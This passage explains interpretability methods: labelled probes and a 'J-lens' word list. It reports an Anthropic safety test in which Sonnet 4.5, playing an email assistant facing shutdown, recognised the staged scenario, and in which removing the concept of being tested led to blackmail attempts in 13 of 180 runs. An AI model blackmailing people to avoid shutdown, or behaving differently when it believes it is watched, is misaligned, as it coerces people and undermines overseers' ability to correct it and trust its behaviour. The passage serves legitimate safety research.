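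For a question chosen in advance, such as whether a text implies a cat, it is hard to do better than a labelled probe. The probe takes little compute to run on every message, and its false positive rate can be measured on held-out texts. To measure that rate for a list of words, someone must first decide which words count and collect texts to test them on. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

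In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. Early in the prompt, the J-lens list contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as staged. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and related words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Having found the concept this way, researchers could collect examples of staged and genuine situations, train a probe to separate them, and measure how often the probe is wrong.
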